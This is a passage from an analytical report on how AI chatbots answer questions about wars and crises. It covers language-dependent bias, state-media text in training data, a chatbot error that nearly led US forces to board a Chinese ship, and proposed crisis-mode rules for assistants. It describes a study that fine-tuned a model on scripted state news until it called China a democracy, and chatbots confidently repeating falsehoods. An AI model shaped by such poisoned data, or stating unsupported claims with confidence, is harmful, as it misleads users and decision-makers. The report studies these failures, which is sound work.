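The Hebrew figure is only 29 percent below the Arabic one. The average gap of 34 percent also has a standard error of 11 points, so the true average could be anywhere from about 12 to 56 percent.

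GPT-3.5 also answered 50 times in Hebrew that it knew of no such event, compared with 7 times in Arabic. It gave this answer 52 times in Turkish and never in Kurdish. Many Turkish answers to a question about an attack on Kurds instead described 13 dead Turkish soldiers in a cave. This was apparently a garbled account of the 2021 killing of 13 Turkish captives by the PKK, a Kurdish armed group.

GPT-3.5's death tolls in both Hebrew and Arabic were well above those in Arabic news reports from the days after each strike, which agreed with an international conflict database. The Hebrew tolls were lower on average, so when the model gave a number in Hebrew, it was probably closer to the truth. Steinert and Kazenwadel think the model confused individual strikes with deadlier, better-known ones or with running totals for a whole war.

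The denials probably have a simpler cause, which is that few Turkish news reports gave death tolls. The researchers found only one that did for the 50 Turkish airstrikes.

A smaller check with GPT-4 on ten airstrikes from each conflict showed the same pattern, with fewer denials. Both models are now old, and a current assistant would probably search the web for the strike before answering.

### False claims in seven languages

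NewsGuard's January 2025 audit tested ten chatbots in seven languages. NewsGuard's *AI's Multilingual Failure* (2025) gives the results:

| Language | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Russian | 55% |
| Chinese | 51.33% |
| Spanish | 48% |
| German | 43.33% |
| English | 43% |
| Italian | 38.67% |
| French | 34.33% |

NewsGuard's failure rates include non-responses, so some of the gap could come from chatbots declining to answer more often in Russian.

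NewsGuard blames state-run media, which dominate the sources available in some languages. This fits the two highest rates but doesn't explain why Spanish was 14 points worse than French. The choice of claims alone could produce a gap of that size, unless NewsGuard tested the same claims in every language.

*Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), a later audit for NewsGuard, tested 11 chatbots on the same ten pro-China falsehoods in English and Mandarin. With neutral and leading prompts, the chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 24 percent of English responses and 33 percent of Mandarin ones. When asked whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, Mistral's assistant said in English that there was no credible evidence, but in Mandarin it said yes and cited the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

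Eight chatbots did worse in Mandarin, but ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English. If each chatbot were equally likely to do worse in either language, at least eight of the eleven would do worse in Mandarin about 11 percent of the time, so this split alone is weak evidence. The results for single chatbots are weaker still. Meta AI's rate, for example, rose from 10 to 25 percent, a change from 2 responses in 20 to 5.

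The subject of the claims mattered more than the language of the question. The chatbots repeated 35 percent of claims about Taiwan and 20 percent of claims about the West. Lin and Blachez suggest that foreign media rarely cover local Taiwanese news, which leaves Chinese state media to fill the gap.

### State media in the training data

The best evidence on why language matters comes from six linked studies in *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). The researchers searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset derived from Common Crawl, for long passages that matched Chinese news the state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent, roughly 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged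 from 3 to 24 percent.

Commercial companies don't publish their training data, so the researchers gave the companies' models the first ten words of distinctive phrases from state media. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, which suggests that the training data included them.

To test whether such text changes answers, the researchers further trained Llama 2 13B, a small open model, on one of three sets of Chinese documents: news scripted by the state, other state-controlled news on similar subjects and dates, or random web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. The original model answered that China was an autocracy, but after training on all 64,000 scripted articles, it called China a democratic country.

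This is the only one of the six studies that changes the training data and observes the effect, so the causal claim depends heavily on it. It shows that scripted news can shift a model's answers more than other state-controlled news does. But the random web pages also made the model somewhat more favourable, so part of the difference may come from Chinese text in general. The size of the effect may also be different in commercial models. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article by the same researchers, warns that recently added documents influence a model more than earlier ones.

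The researchers then asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine raters compared the answers, translated into the same language, without knowing which language each question had been asked in. For questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3 percent of the time. For other questions, the share was about half, as expected by chance. These percentages do not measure how much more favourable the answers were.

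The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of its language's speakers. In countries with less press freedom, questions in the local language tended to produce answers more favourable to those in power than the same questions did in English. The 37 include Ukraine, Israel, India and Pakistan, but not Russia or Iran.

Companies had retired most of the tested models by the time the paper appeared, so the researchers repeated the work on newer ones, including GPT-5.5, and found the same pattern. *Cross-National Audit*, the page that describes this rerun, excludes questions that a model refused in either language. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6 percent of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5 percent, so the DeepSeek results cover only about two-thirds of the questions.

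### The war in Ukraine in 112 languages

The *Nature* studies concern governments in general. In September 2026 Chupilkin tested whether language also changes how models judge a war. He asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash how far they agreed with 20 statements about the war in Ukraine. He repeated each statement ten times in each of 112 languages, which gave 67,200 scores. His measure is

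balance = average agreement with the 10 pro-Russian statements − average agreement with the 10 pro-Ukrainian ones.

It runs from −100, complete agreement with Ukraine's side, to 100, complete agreement with Russia's.

| Language | Balance |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.49 |
| Swedish | −53.87 |
| Russian | −44.97 |
| Mandarin Chinese | −42.72 |
| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27.31 |

The models favoured Ukraine's side in every language, including Russian, but by about 25.5 points more in Ukrainian than in Russian. If that difference came equally from pro-Ukrainian and pro-Russian statements, the models would agree with the pro-Ukrainian ones about 13 points more in Ukrainian than in Russian, and with the pro-Russian ones about 13 points less.

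The Sango result may have little to do with Russia. A model that works poorly in a language may give middling scores to everything, which would move its balance towards zero. Software both translated the statements and checked the translations, so undetected errors could have the same effect. Neither problem seems likely to explain the results for Russian or Mandarin, in which models work well.

Chupilkin also found that balances were more pro-Ukrainian in the languages of countries that gave more aid to Ukraine relative to the size of their economies (a correlation of −0.71 across 41 donors). Propaganda in the training data could produce this pattern, but so could ordinary people writing what they think. A model trained on Polish text would learn many pro-Ukrainian opinions even if no government had tried to influence it.

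In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) gave Russian wartime narratives, in Russian, to four open models built on the same base. The model adapted for Ukrainian users resisted the narratives least, and the Russian-oriented model rejected them most strongly. They tested only ten narratives, without the safeguards that commercial products add. Still, an organisation shouldn't choose a model for use in a conflict because of the country it was designed for.

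### Why the cited sources hardly changed

ISD's study of Russian state-attributed sources seems to contradict these findings. Maristany de las Casas reports that language had "limited impact" on how often chatbots cited them. Such sources appeared in 12 of 60 responses in Spanish and Italian, and in 9 of 60 in French and German.

The fifth language was English, so ISD tested neither Russian nor Ukrainian. All five are the main languages of countries with fairly free media, and the *Nature* studies predict little difference between such languages. The sample was also small, so ISD could have missed a moderate difference. The gap between 9 and 12 responses is 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 14 points.

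The studies also measured different things. ISD counted links, while Waight and colleagues judged how favourable an answer was. In Spanish and Italian, chatbots cited mostly English sources, so users of different languages were partly getting the same search results. An assistant could cite the same English article to a Russian speaker and a Ukrainian speaker but summarise it differently for each.

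### False answers, disputed figures and slanted words

An assistant can answer the same question differently in two languages without either answer being wrong. Suppose a missile hits a market. Local health officials say that 40 people died, the attacking army says it killed 12 fighters, and no independent investigator has reached the site. An auditor could score the answers as follows.

| Answer | Accuracy | Wording |
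|---|---|---|
| "No missile hit the market." | False | Not scored |
| "Forty people died." | Unsupported: states a disputed figure as fact | Neutral |
| "Health officials report 40 deaths. The army says it killed 12 fighters." | Correct | Neutral |
| "Health officials allege 40 deaths. The army says it eliminated 12 terrorists." | Correct | Slanted towards the army |

An answer that gives a disputed casualty figure should earn full marks if it says who gave the figure and includes the main competing one. The answer key is provisional. If investigators later count 31 bodies, "Forty people died" becomes false, but an answer that attributes both figures is still an accurate account of what each side had said.

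An answer can quote both sides' figures without treating the midpoint as the best estimate. *Estimating conflict losses and reporting biases*, a statistical study of the war in Ukraine, concludes that each side probably overestimates the other's personnel losses and that Russian sources understate Russia's own. Russia's true losses therefore probably lie between the two sides' claims, but they could be much closer to one of them.

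Slanted wording needs its own score, because an accurate answer can still take a side. Lin and Blachez measured it by counting set phrases from Chinese propaganda, which appeared in 7 percent of English responses and 18 percent of Mandarin ones. A phrase count is crude, since it could include an answer that merely quotes a Chinese official. Waight and colleagues translated both answers into one language and had people compare them without labels, which is slower but fairer.

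Omissions are harder to classify. In Steinert and Kazenwadel's study, GPT-3.5 mentioned killed children six times as often in Arabic as in Hebrew, and used the word "terrorist" more than six times as often in Hebrew as in Arabic. Using the word "terrorist" is a choice of label, but an answer that leaves out the fact that children died may be incomplete rather than slanted.

Questions about blame combine fact and judgement, so auditors should assess the two separately. Who fired a missile is a factual question, and "not yet known" is the right answer until there is good evidence. Who bears responsibility for a war has no agreed answer, but auditors can check whether a model applies the same standard to both sides by inventing a case and then swapping the countries.

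*Poli-Bias* (2026) compares pairs of answers about rival countries. In one example, Mistral Small 3.2 had to give a legal classification for a fictional report that Armenian forces had recruited about 3,500 children from Azerbaijani communities. The two answers began almost identically and differed only later, so a judge who read just the first paragraph would have missed the difference.

### Whether the gap widens in a crisis

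No study seems to have measured a language gap both before and during a crisis. Chupilkin collected his data once, in the fifth year of the war in Ukraine, and Steinert and Kazenwadel asked about airstrikes that were years old. NewsGuard's two language audits used different claims and different versions of several chatbots, so they can't show a trend either.

The part of the gap that comes from training data should stay the same when a war breaks out, but the part that comes from search could change. It might widen if each country's media repeat their own army's account and a search in Hebrew or Persian finds mainly those pages. It might narrow if every outlet relies on the same few agency reports. In Lin and Blachez's audit, the gap between Mandarin and English was 5 points for claims about Taiwan and 10 points for claims about the West. The chatbots did badly in both languages where reliable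 coverage was scarce.

The closest evidence from an actual crisis is ADL's finding that some chatbots answering in Persian seemed to have no information about the 2026 Iran war. This may be a search failure in one language. The finding doesn't show how the same chatbots handled Persian questions before the war.

An auditor who ran a before-and-after test in two languages would also have to decide whether to measure the gap between them in percentage points or as a ratio. Suppose the war raised the error rate from 20 to 30 percent in English and from 30 to 45 percent in Persian. The gap would have grown from 10 to 15 points, but the ratio would be unchanged because errors rose by half in both languages.

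## Errors in military and intelligence use

Intelligence analysts, who can see secret evidence and whose reports can send troops into action, use AI assistants during wars. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) reports that a chatbot's mistake nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026. The article relies on four unnamed people familiar with the incident.

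During the US war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report and circulated it, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026).

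The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (2026) reports that two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked at the intelligence more closely and discovered that the analyst had used a chatbot and that it had misidentified the cargo. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

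One source said the report "almost started a war". That is one person's judgement. A boarding might have ended peacefully, but a clash with China would have been far more dangerous than the boardings American forces were already carrying out. On 20 May, for example, US Marines boarded an Iranian-flagged tanker suspected of trying to break the American blockade, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026).

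### Where checks were missing

The error passed through five steps before anyone caught it.

| Step | What happened | Check that might have caught the error |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The analyst asked a chatbot about the cargo | A cargo specialist reads the manifest |
| Analysis | The chatbot combined open and secret sources | The analyst traces each claim to a document |
| Writing | AI put the finding into a standard format | A label states that a chatbot identified the cargo |
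| Circulation | The report spread through the military | A second analyst reviews the evidence before release |
| Planning | Troops and aircraft got ready | Planners ask for the evidence before forces move |

Somebody may have made some of these checks badly, but the published accounts mention none before the last-minute review.

The writing step probably did the most to hide the problem. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Officers have learned to trust that format because producing it used to take some work by a trained person, who would normally have looked at the sources. When AI can produce the format in seconds, it is no longer good evidence that anyone has looked at them.

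It is unclear how the chatbot went wrong. It may have invented the nuclear components, misinterpreted an entry in the manifest, or linked the ship to intercepted messages about a different one. A better model might avoid the first two mistakes, but the third could also come from a badly labelled database. CNN's sources didn't establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The distinction may not matter much, since a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

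The whole story also depends on CNN's reporting. Ynet, Israel National News and Schuler all retell CNN's article, so their agreement adds no confirmation. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* reverses a step, saying that a special operations analyst discovered that AI had produced the report.

The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, where the information about the cargo came from, did not respond to CNN. *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, reports that three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked a few days later for inspectors general to investigate. They also asked whether the military had kept other serious failures of AI targeting from the public. Their letter cites public reports, so it isn't independent evidence that the incident happened.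 Neither the Pentagon nor the inspectors general seem to have published an account of it.

### The same error rate at a higher cost

Nothing in CNN's account suggests that an enemy planted the falsehood or that the war made the chatbot less accurate. The analyst asked what cargo a ship was carrying, which is an easier kind of question than forecasting a war from incomplete news. A chatbot could have made the same mistake in peacetime, but the mistake was more dangerous during the war because armed forces were nearby and ready to act on it.

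A simple formula separates the error rate from the cost of an error:

expected harm = number of answers × error rate × share of errors that checks miss × harm per missed error.

Suppose analysts ask a chatbot about 500 cargoes a month and it gets 2 percent, or 10, wrong. Checks catch nine, so one false report reaches commanders. In peacetime they waste a day following the wrong ship, counted here as 1 unit of harm. In a war they might board it. If a boarding has a 1 in 100 chance of starting a clash that does 10,000 units of harm, the average harm from boarding is 100 units.

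| | Error rate | Errors that checks miss | Harm per missed error | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm month | 2% | 1 of 10 | 1 | 1 |
| War, same checks | 2% | 1 of 10 | 100 | 100 |
| War, hurried checks | 2% | 3 of 10 | 100 | 300 |

The chatbot is 98 percent accurate in every row, but the expected harm is up to 300 times higher in the war. An audit that measured only accuracy would miss this increase. To keep the harm at its peacetime level with the same checks, the chatbot would have to get only 0.02 percent of cargoes wrong. Nobody can improve a model that much on the day a war begins. Better checks are more realistic, especially as most of the 500 reports will never lead anyone to board a ship, so the slowest checks can be kept for the few that might.

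Checking takes time, and a ship that really was carrying nuclear components might reach port in the meantime. In this case, though, officials found the error between the first preparations and the planned boarding, so the check can't have taken very long. A commander could also send the aircraft and have someone read the manifest while they are on their way, since aircraft can turn back but a boarding is hard to undo.

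Even a very accurate chatbot would produce mostly false alarms about something as rare as a ship carrying nuclear components. Suppose 1 ship in 10,000 carries them, and the chatbot always recognises that ship but also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others. Among 10,000 ships, it would raise one true alarm and about ten false ones. It would classify about 99.9 percent of the ships correctly, but only about 9 percent of its alarms would be correct. The real figures are unknown, and an alarm would be more likely to be correct if intelligence already pointed to that ship. Still, analysts should investigate an alarm like this before anyone launches an operation because of it.

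One close call can't establish an error rate. One of CNN's sources said that this kind of "hallucination", a false statement that a model makes up, had happened more than once in the intelligence community. But the source gave no numbers, and more errors might reflect heavier use. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that US forces used AI more in the Iran war than in any earlier conflict.

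### The school in Minab

The senators' letter also cited the missile strike on the girls' school in Minab, which Grok later misidentified. An AI targeting platform had reportedly relied on outdated geographical data. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, slightly fewer than ASL19 reported.

According to Military Times, people briefed on the early findings told CNN that US Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from old intelligence, supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, that did not show the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a later Los Angeles Times account in which investigators found that the two main failures were a missed analyst's note and military systems that did not exchange information.

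Accounts differ on who or what was to blame. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) relied on former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. In October, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Maven, the military's AI targeting platform, had recommended the site. Retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human made the final decision. The Pentagon had not yet published its own inquiry.

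These accounts may all be true. Software could have recommended the school because one person had not updated a record, and another person could have approved the recommendation without checking it. It is unclear whether an assistant played any part, so Minab is weaker evidence about chatbots than the ship. But it shows how war can make an old mistake more harmful. The record was almost certainly wrong before the war, when nobody was using it to aim a missile and there was time to correct it.

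Checking targets is harder once the bombing starts. The Washington Post reported that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Spending half an hour checking each one would take at least 500 hours, or about 21 people working nonstop for a day. A force of more than 50,000 could do this, but only if enough of its members knew how and planners waited for them to finish.

### Rules for AI-assisted intelligence

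Intelligence agencies had rules about evidence long before chatbots. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the American standard for analysis issued in 2015, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, and distinguish evidence from their own judgements. It is unclear whether this standard covered the report on the ship, because raw reports and finished analysis follow different rules.

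A chatbot can blur the distinction between what intelligence sources contain and what has been inferred from them. If a report states that "signals intelligence indicates nuclear components", readers will assume that someone intercepted a message about the components, but a chatbot may have inferred their existence from a message about something else. A more accurate version would be: "A chatbot identified the cargo from the manifest and intercepted messages. No analyst has checked its answer against either. Confidence in the identification is low."

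An analyst has to decide both how probable a claim is and how confident to be in that estimate. For example, an analyst may think it 60 percent likely that a ship carries weapons parts but have low confidence in that figure because it depends on one unchecked source. A model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for the analyst's judgment. Zhang and Wang found that models' stated confidence was high for most of the false photo locations they accepted.

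A label reading only "AI-assisted" would soon become useless. According to CNN, officials want to use AI in nearly every part of their work, so nearly every report would carry the label. Readers need to know whether the AI corrected the report's spelling, which is harmless, or identified a ship's cargo, which is the whole basis of the report.

Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, commissioned a study of these problems from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute. The UK government's April 2024 summary of the study, *AI will be key to future national security decision making*, reports that AI can add to the uncertainty already present in intelligence. CETaS recommended more guidance, and training for analysts, ministers and senior officials. It also warned that refusing to use AI could make assessments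 less valuable, since analysts have far more data than they can read.

Training the people who receive reports is sensible but would not have been enough here, because even an officer who fully understands chatbots can't discount a chatbot's claim without knowing that it came from one. Agencies could also ignore these recommendations.

The Pentagon's principles require military AI to be traceable, reliable and governable, and require personnel to exercise appropriate judgement. The report on the ship seems to have failed the traceability requirement, since officials learned of the chatbot only when they investigated. The principles don't specify what an analyst should check before sending a report. Schuler writes that military and intelligence organisations follow different safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output. Another of CNN's sources said there was "no real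 guidance" on how having a human in the loop would prevent civilian casualties or attacks on friendly forces.

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading AI models at all classification levels. He promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". Some of those barriers may be pointless, but others that seem pointless, such as a required second review, can catch mistakes.

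Requiring a human to approve each report won't help much if that person trusts the chatbot. Research from the Wharton business school, described in Defense One (2026), found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results, and sometimes rely on the model even when they know it is wrong. The research concerned users of language models in general, and trained analysts may be more careful. But several people presumably handled the report on the ship before anyone questioned it.

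A second reviewer helps most when working independently of the first. If two reviewers each catch 70 percent of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 9 percent. If both read the same polished report and neither opens the manifest, they will tend to miss the same errors, so the second reviewer adds little.

The senators wrote that strong standards should ensure no circulated intelligence "contains AI-generated errors". No standard can guarantee that, just as none has kept human errors out of intelligence. A more practical standard would require a person who did not write the report to read the original evidence for its main claim before anyone uses force because of it. For the Chinese ship, that would have meant reading the manifest and the intercepted messages.

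## What a crisis mode could change, and what it would cost

A crisis mode is a temporary change in how an assistant answers, which staff at the company that runs it switch on for a particular event. The company could use it to add an extra check on answers. That check has to come from the company because someone who asks an assistant about a nearby explosion has no second reader, whereas an intelligence agency can order a second person to read a ship's manifest.

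Most of the errors described so far also occur with ordinary breaking news, so a cheap measure that reduces them should be in place all year. A crisis mode makes sense only for measures that are too expensive or annoying for a normal week but worthwhile on the first night of a war.

### Starting it, limiting it and ending it

A surge in questions is the fastest signal that a crisis has begun. Within minutes, the company can see that thousands of people are asking about a port that hardly anyone asked about the day before. But a football final or a singer's death also causes a surge. So does a hoax, though a hoax may be a good reason to switch on crisis mode anyway.

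News alerts are more specific. A rule might require reports from three news agencies before crisis mode starts, but the assistant would answer as usual for the first hour or so, and for much longer after a coup in a country with few reporters. Official notice is slower still and easier to abuse. An emergency announcement may come from a government that has just seized power, and a government that has ordered a secret strike has a reason not to announce one.

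It seems best to require stronger evidence of a crisis for measures that would do more harm in a false alarm. A surge could automatically turn on web search, which does little harm if there is no crisis. A person should confirm that something has happened before the assistant starts declining questions.

In February 2026, the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), which also studied AI for British intelligence, proposed a larger role for government. CETaS reviewed existing research, interviewed 25 experts and simulated a security incident involving AI, according to *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (Horton, 2026). It wants the British government to have a response plan for AI-driven false information, with indicators to monitor and severity thresholds for escalating. It also wants formal arrangements for sharing data with AI companies.

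CETaS counted at least 15 crises between July 2024 and December 2025 in which AI "information threats" played a role. Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises* lists deepfakes, bot networks and attempts to corrupt training data among these threats. The count therefore doesn't show that assistants failed in 15 crises, or did worse than usual in any of them.

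A government needs thresholds for its own crisis response, and Britain may need them more than most. Full Fact (2026) argues that no single British institution is responsible for keeping reliable information visible during a crisis. Letting the same thresholds control what an assistant says would be riskier, because a government at war could then restrict answers about its own conduct by declaring a crisis. Companies can reduce this risk by treating an official notice as one signal among several and publishing the reason each time they switch crisis mode on.

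The company then has to decide which questions the mode covers. People in many countries ask about the same war, so the mode should apply in every language, but only to questions about what has happened since the event began, including casualties, responsibility, footage and safe routes. Questions about the width of a strait or the history of a dispute can be answered as usual. Google already makes a similar distinction with its AI Overviews. Software will misclassify some questions. For example, a filter that looks for place names would miss "Was the port bombed last night?" because it doesn't name the port or the country.

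The mode also needs to expire unless someone renews it. Otherwise, a mode that a company switched on for the invasion of Ukraine could have been running for nearly five years. For declining to answer, a 72-hour limit seems reasonable, because a major event usually gets careful coverage within a day or so. Checks on false stories should last longer, since six chatbots were still repeating the story about Chinese cargo planes to Iran six days after it appeared.

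### Searching and dating the answer

Forced web search has the best evidence behind it. It addresses the routing failure that led ChatGPT to deny Maduro's capture, and the chatbots in Suzgun and colleagues' study did far worse on news questions without search. A company can make the change in minutes without retraining the model.

Forcing a search adds delay and expense, and exposes the assistant to whatever is online. It also makes models less likely to decline questions that have no answer yet. In *Riot Starter* (Stockwell, 2026), a CETaS researcher describes the result, in which chatbots fill gaps with poor-quality material and present it with authority when they could have acknowledged their limits. A company that forces a search should therefore also make it easier for the assistant to say that it found nothing reliable.

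Still, there seems to be little reason to force searches only during a war, because an assistant that searches for every question about recent events doesn't need anyone to recognise the crisis first. A crisis mode could add searches for questions that may or may not concern the event, such as the one about the port.

Giving dates and times would have fewer drawbacks. An assistant could begin, "As of 06:40, the latest report I found is from 05:55", and give the time of each casualty figure. Perplexity's denial of Maduro's capture included the phrase "as of late 2025", which gave careful readers a clue to how old its information was. It is less clear how many people would notice such details.

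A date can also mislead. If the assistant shows only the time of its answer, a death toll from yesterday will look new. The time on a web page isn't always reliable either, since outlets update old articles without changing the figures in them. The assistant should give the time of the report each figure came from where it can, and search again when someone returns to the conversation the next day.

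### When declining is better than answering

A crisis mode could also raise the level of confidence an assistant needs before it answers. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs L and declining is worth 0. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the expected value of answering is

p − (1 − p) × L.

This is positive only if

p > L / (1 + L).

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the assistant should answer when it is more than 50 percent confident. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold rises to 80 percent, and at nine times it rises to 90 percent. A wrong answer to "Is the road to the border safe?" could do more harm than a wrong answer to "What type of missile was it?", so the assistant should need more confidence to answer the question about the road.

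The rule works only if the assistant's confidence is well calibrated, meaning that the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right about 80 percent of the time. The table shows what happens when it isn't, assuming that L is 4 and the assistant gets 300 questions, 100 at each level of confidence.

| | Calm | Crisis, overconfident | Crisis, confidence tells us nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when 95% confident | 95% | 85% | 65% |
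| Right when 85% confident | 85% | 65% | 65% |
| Right when 60% confident | 60% | 50% | 65% |
| Total value, answering above 80% | 100 | −50 | −150 |
| Total value, answering above 90% | 75 | 25 | −75 |

In the calm period, the 80 percent threshold works as intended. In the second column, the assistant has become overconfident, and the same threshold does more harm than good. Raising it to 90 percent solves the problem, because the most confident answers are still the most accurate. In the last column, the assistant is as likely to be right when it is unsure as when it is nearly certain. No threshold on its confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones, and the best it can do is decline all 300 questions.

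A data void could easily produce something like the last column, because an assistant that mistakes copies of one post for separate confirmations becomes very confident without good reason. Some evidence of this kind of failure comes from photographs. The models in Zhang and Wang's study were so confident in the false locations they accepted that an 80 percent confidence threshold would have stopped only about one in six of those errors. Nobody seems to have measured this for questions about a war in its first hours.

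A company could instead require certain evidence before the assistant states a claim as fact. For example, the assistant might say that a missile hit the port only if two outlets had reported it from their own sources. This isn't foolproof, since the newspapers that carried the cargo plane story relied on the same misread flight data, but people can at least inspect the rule and correct it.

The formula also sets the value of declining at 0, which is often wrong. Someone who gets no answer may open a social media app and believe the first post. If that post is right with probability q, believing it has an expected value of q − (1 − q) × L, so the assistant does better by answering whenever p is greater than q. The penalty for an error, L, drops out because the person risks being wrong in either case. If the posts are right half the time, even an assistant that is 60 percent accurate is an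 improvement. If the person would otherwise read a good news agency's live page that is right 95 percent of the time, the assistant should send them there unless it can be more accurate than that.

The best argument against a crisis mode that simply refuses to answer is that its benefit depends largely on where people go next. The assistant should therefore link to good live coverage whenever it declines. Measuring how many people follow the link would be worthwhile, because there is little reason to refuse if most of them ignore it.

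An assistant that is unsure what happened can often still report what is known. It might be only 55 percent confident that a missile hit the port but 98 percent confident that the port authority has reported an explosion and the defence ministry has denied an attack. It can give both statements and add that no independent report has established whether a missile hit. A crisis mode should therefore apply the threshold to each claim separately.

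### Warnings on the screen

CETaS recommends that chatbots display a pop-up warning that people can't rely on the results while an incident is still unfolding, according to The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI’s role in fake news*. The pop-up would be easy to build and wouldn't change the answers. It would also tell users about a weakness they may not know about, especially if an assistant usually answers them well.

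The same warning appears above right and wrong answers, so it also leads readers to disregard right ones. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are right, and the warning leads a fifth of readers to disregard the answer they see. On average, readers lose 18 right answers and avoid 2 wrong ones. If a wrong answer is four times as bad as a right one is good, the warning does net harm, since 2 × 4 is less than 18. It would help only if accuracy fell below 80 percent, which is again the threshold L / (1 + L).

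The calculation is too pessimistic if the warning makes people check an answer rather than ignore it, and too optimistic if they stop noticing the warning after seeing it a few times. Nearly every assistant already says it can make mistakes, so another general warning may not change much. A specific one should do better, for example "No reporter has reached the site, and both death tolls come from the warring parties." It also needs to come before the answer.

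A specific warning depends on the assistant identifying what is uncertain, so it fails in some of the same cases as the answering threshold. A general pop-up works even when the model is confidently wrong. Companies could show it once at the start of a conversation about the event and give the details in the answer.

CETaS also wants the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to open new channels for AI companies to share information on threats. This might help when a false story spreads to several assistants at once. If one company's staff establish that a video comes from 2020, the others have little need to repeat the work.

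### Blocking sources or labelling them

A company could keep known propaganda sites out of an assistant's search results during a crisis. ISD, which published a study of chatbots and Russian sources in October 2025, wants AI companies to develop and maintain a shared list of state-attributed sources. Maristany de las Casas suggests building on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which OpenAI, Google and xAI have signed. He recommends that companies block the Russian sources on the list or label them clearly and state who owns them.

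Blocking Pravda, the best-known propaganda network, would probably prevent few false answers. In the test by Alyukov and colleagues, only 4 of the 21 false answers relied on a link to a Pravda site. A block would also have had the small benefit of removing Pravda links from 30 answers that did not support the falsehood, some of which had treated a Pravda site as one side of a dispute.

A broader list would catch more sources, but it could also block official statements that users need. ISD's definition of state-attributed sources covers official government channels, media under a government's editorial control, and sites that hide their links to the state. In a war, the official channels are often the only source for what one side claims. A person who asks how Moscow explains a strike needs the foreign ministry's statement, even if it is false. If the assistant can't retrieve that statement,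 it may rely on the other side's account of it or leave it out.

It therefore makes more sense for companies to treat the three kinds of source differently. They can block sites that impersonate news outlets or hide who runs them, and label material from ministries and state broadcasters. Maristany de las Casas seems to favour something similar. ISD's *Popular chatbots are citing Russian state propaganda* quotes him as saying that it is "not only an issue of removal" and that users need context to understand the sources.

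The labels should also apply to every side in a war. ISD studied only Russian sources because its subject was the invasion of Ukraine. During the Iran war, labelling Iranian state media but not statements by the American and Israeli governments would have suggested that only one side had an interest in what people believed.

No list can keep up with a sudden event by itself. Someone registered the fake news site about the Bondi Beach attack on the day of the shooting, and it takes an investigation to show that a site has hidden ties to a state. ISD also found that Grok cited X posts by RT journalists and by influencers who amplify RT. A list of websites would miss these posts unless it also covered individual accounts, and then someone would have to decide which private citizens to include.

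### Pictures, suspects and human reviewers

A crisis mode could stop an assistant from calling a new picture real or fake based on how it looks. The errors over Gaza and Minab are a strong argument for this. In Britain, Grok labelled a genuine Metropolitan Police video of a protest as fake, and its claim got two million views, according to The Independent.

A complete ban on verdicts would remove correct ones too. Before the Community Note appeared, about two-thirds of Grok's replies did not accept the fake airport video. The rule could instead allow conclusions that a reader can check, such as "This clip was online in 2020, at this link", a match with a published fact-check or a detected watermark. Without any of these, the assistant can describe what is visible, point out any readable text and say that it can't tell where the picture comes from. In the first hour, most genuine photographs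 will get this answer, which will frustrate witnesses who have just taken them.

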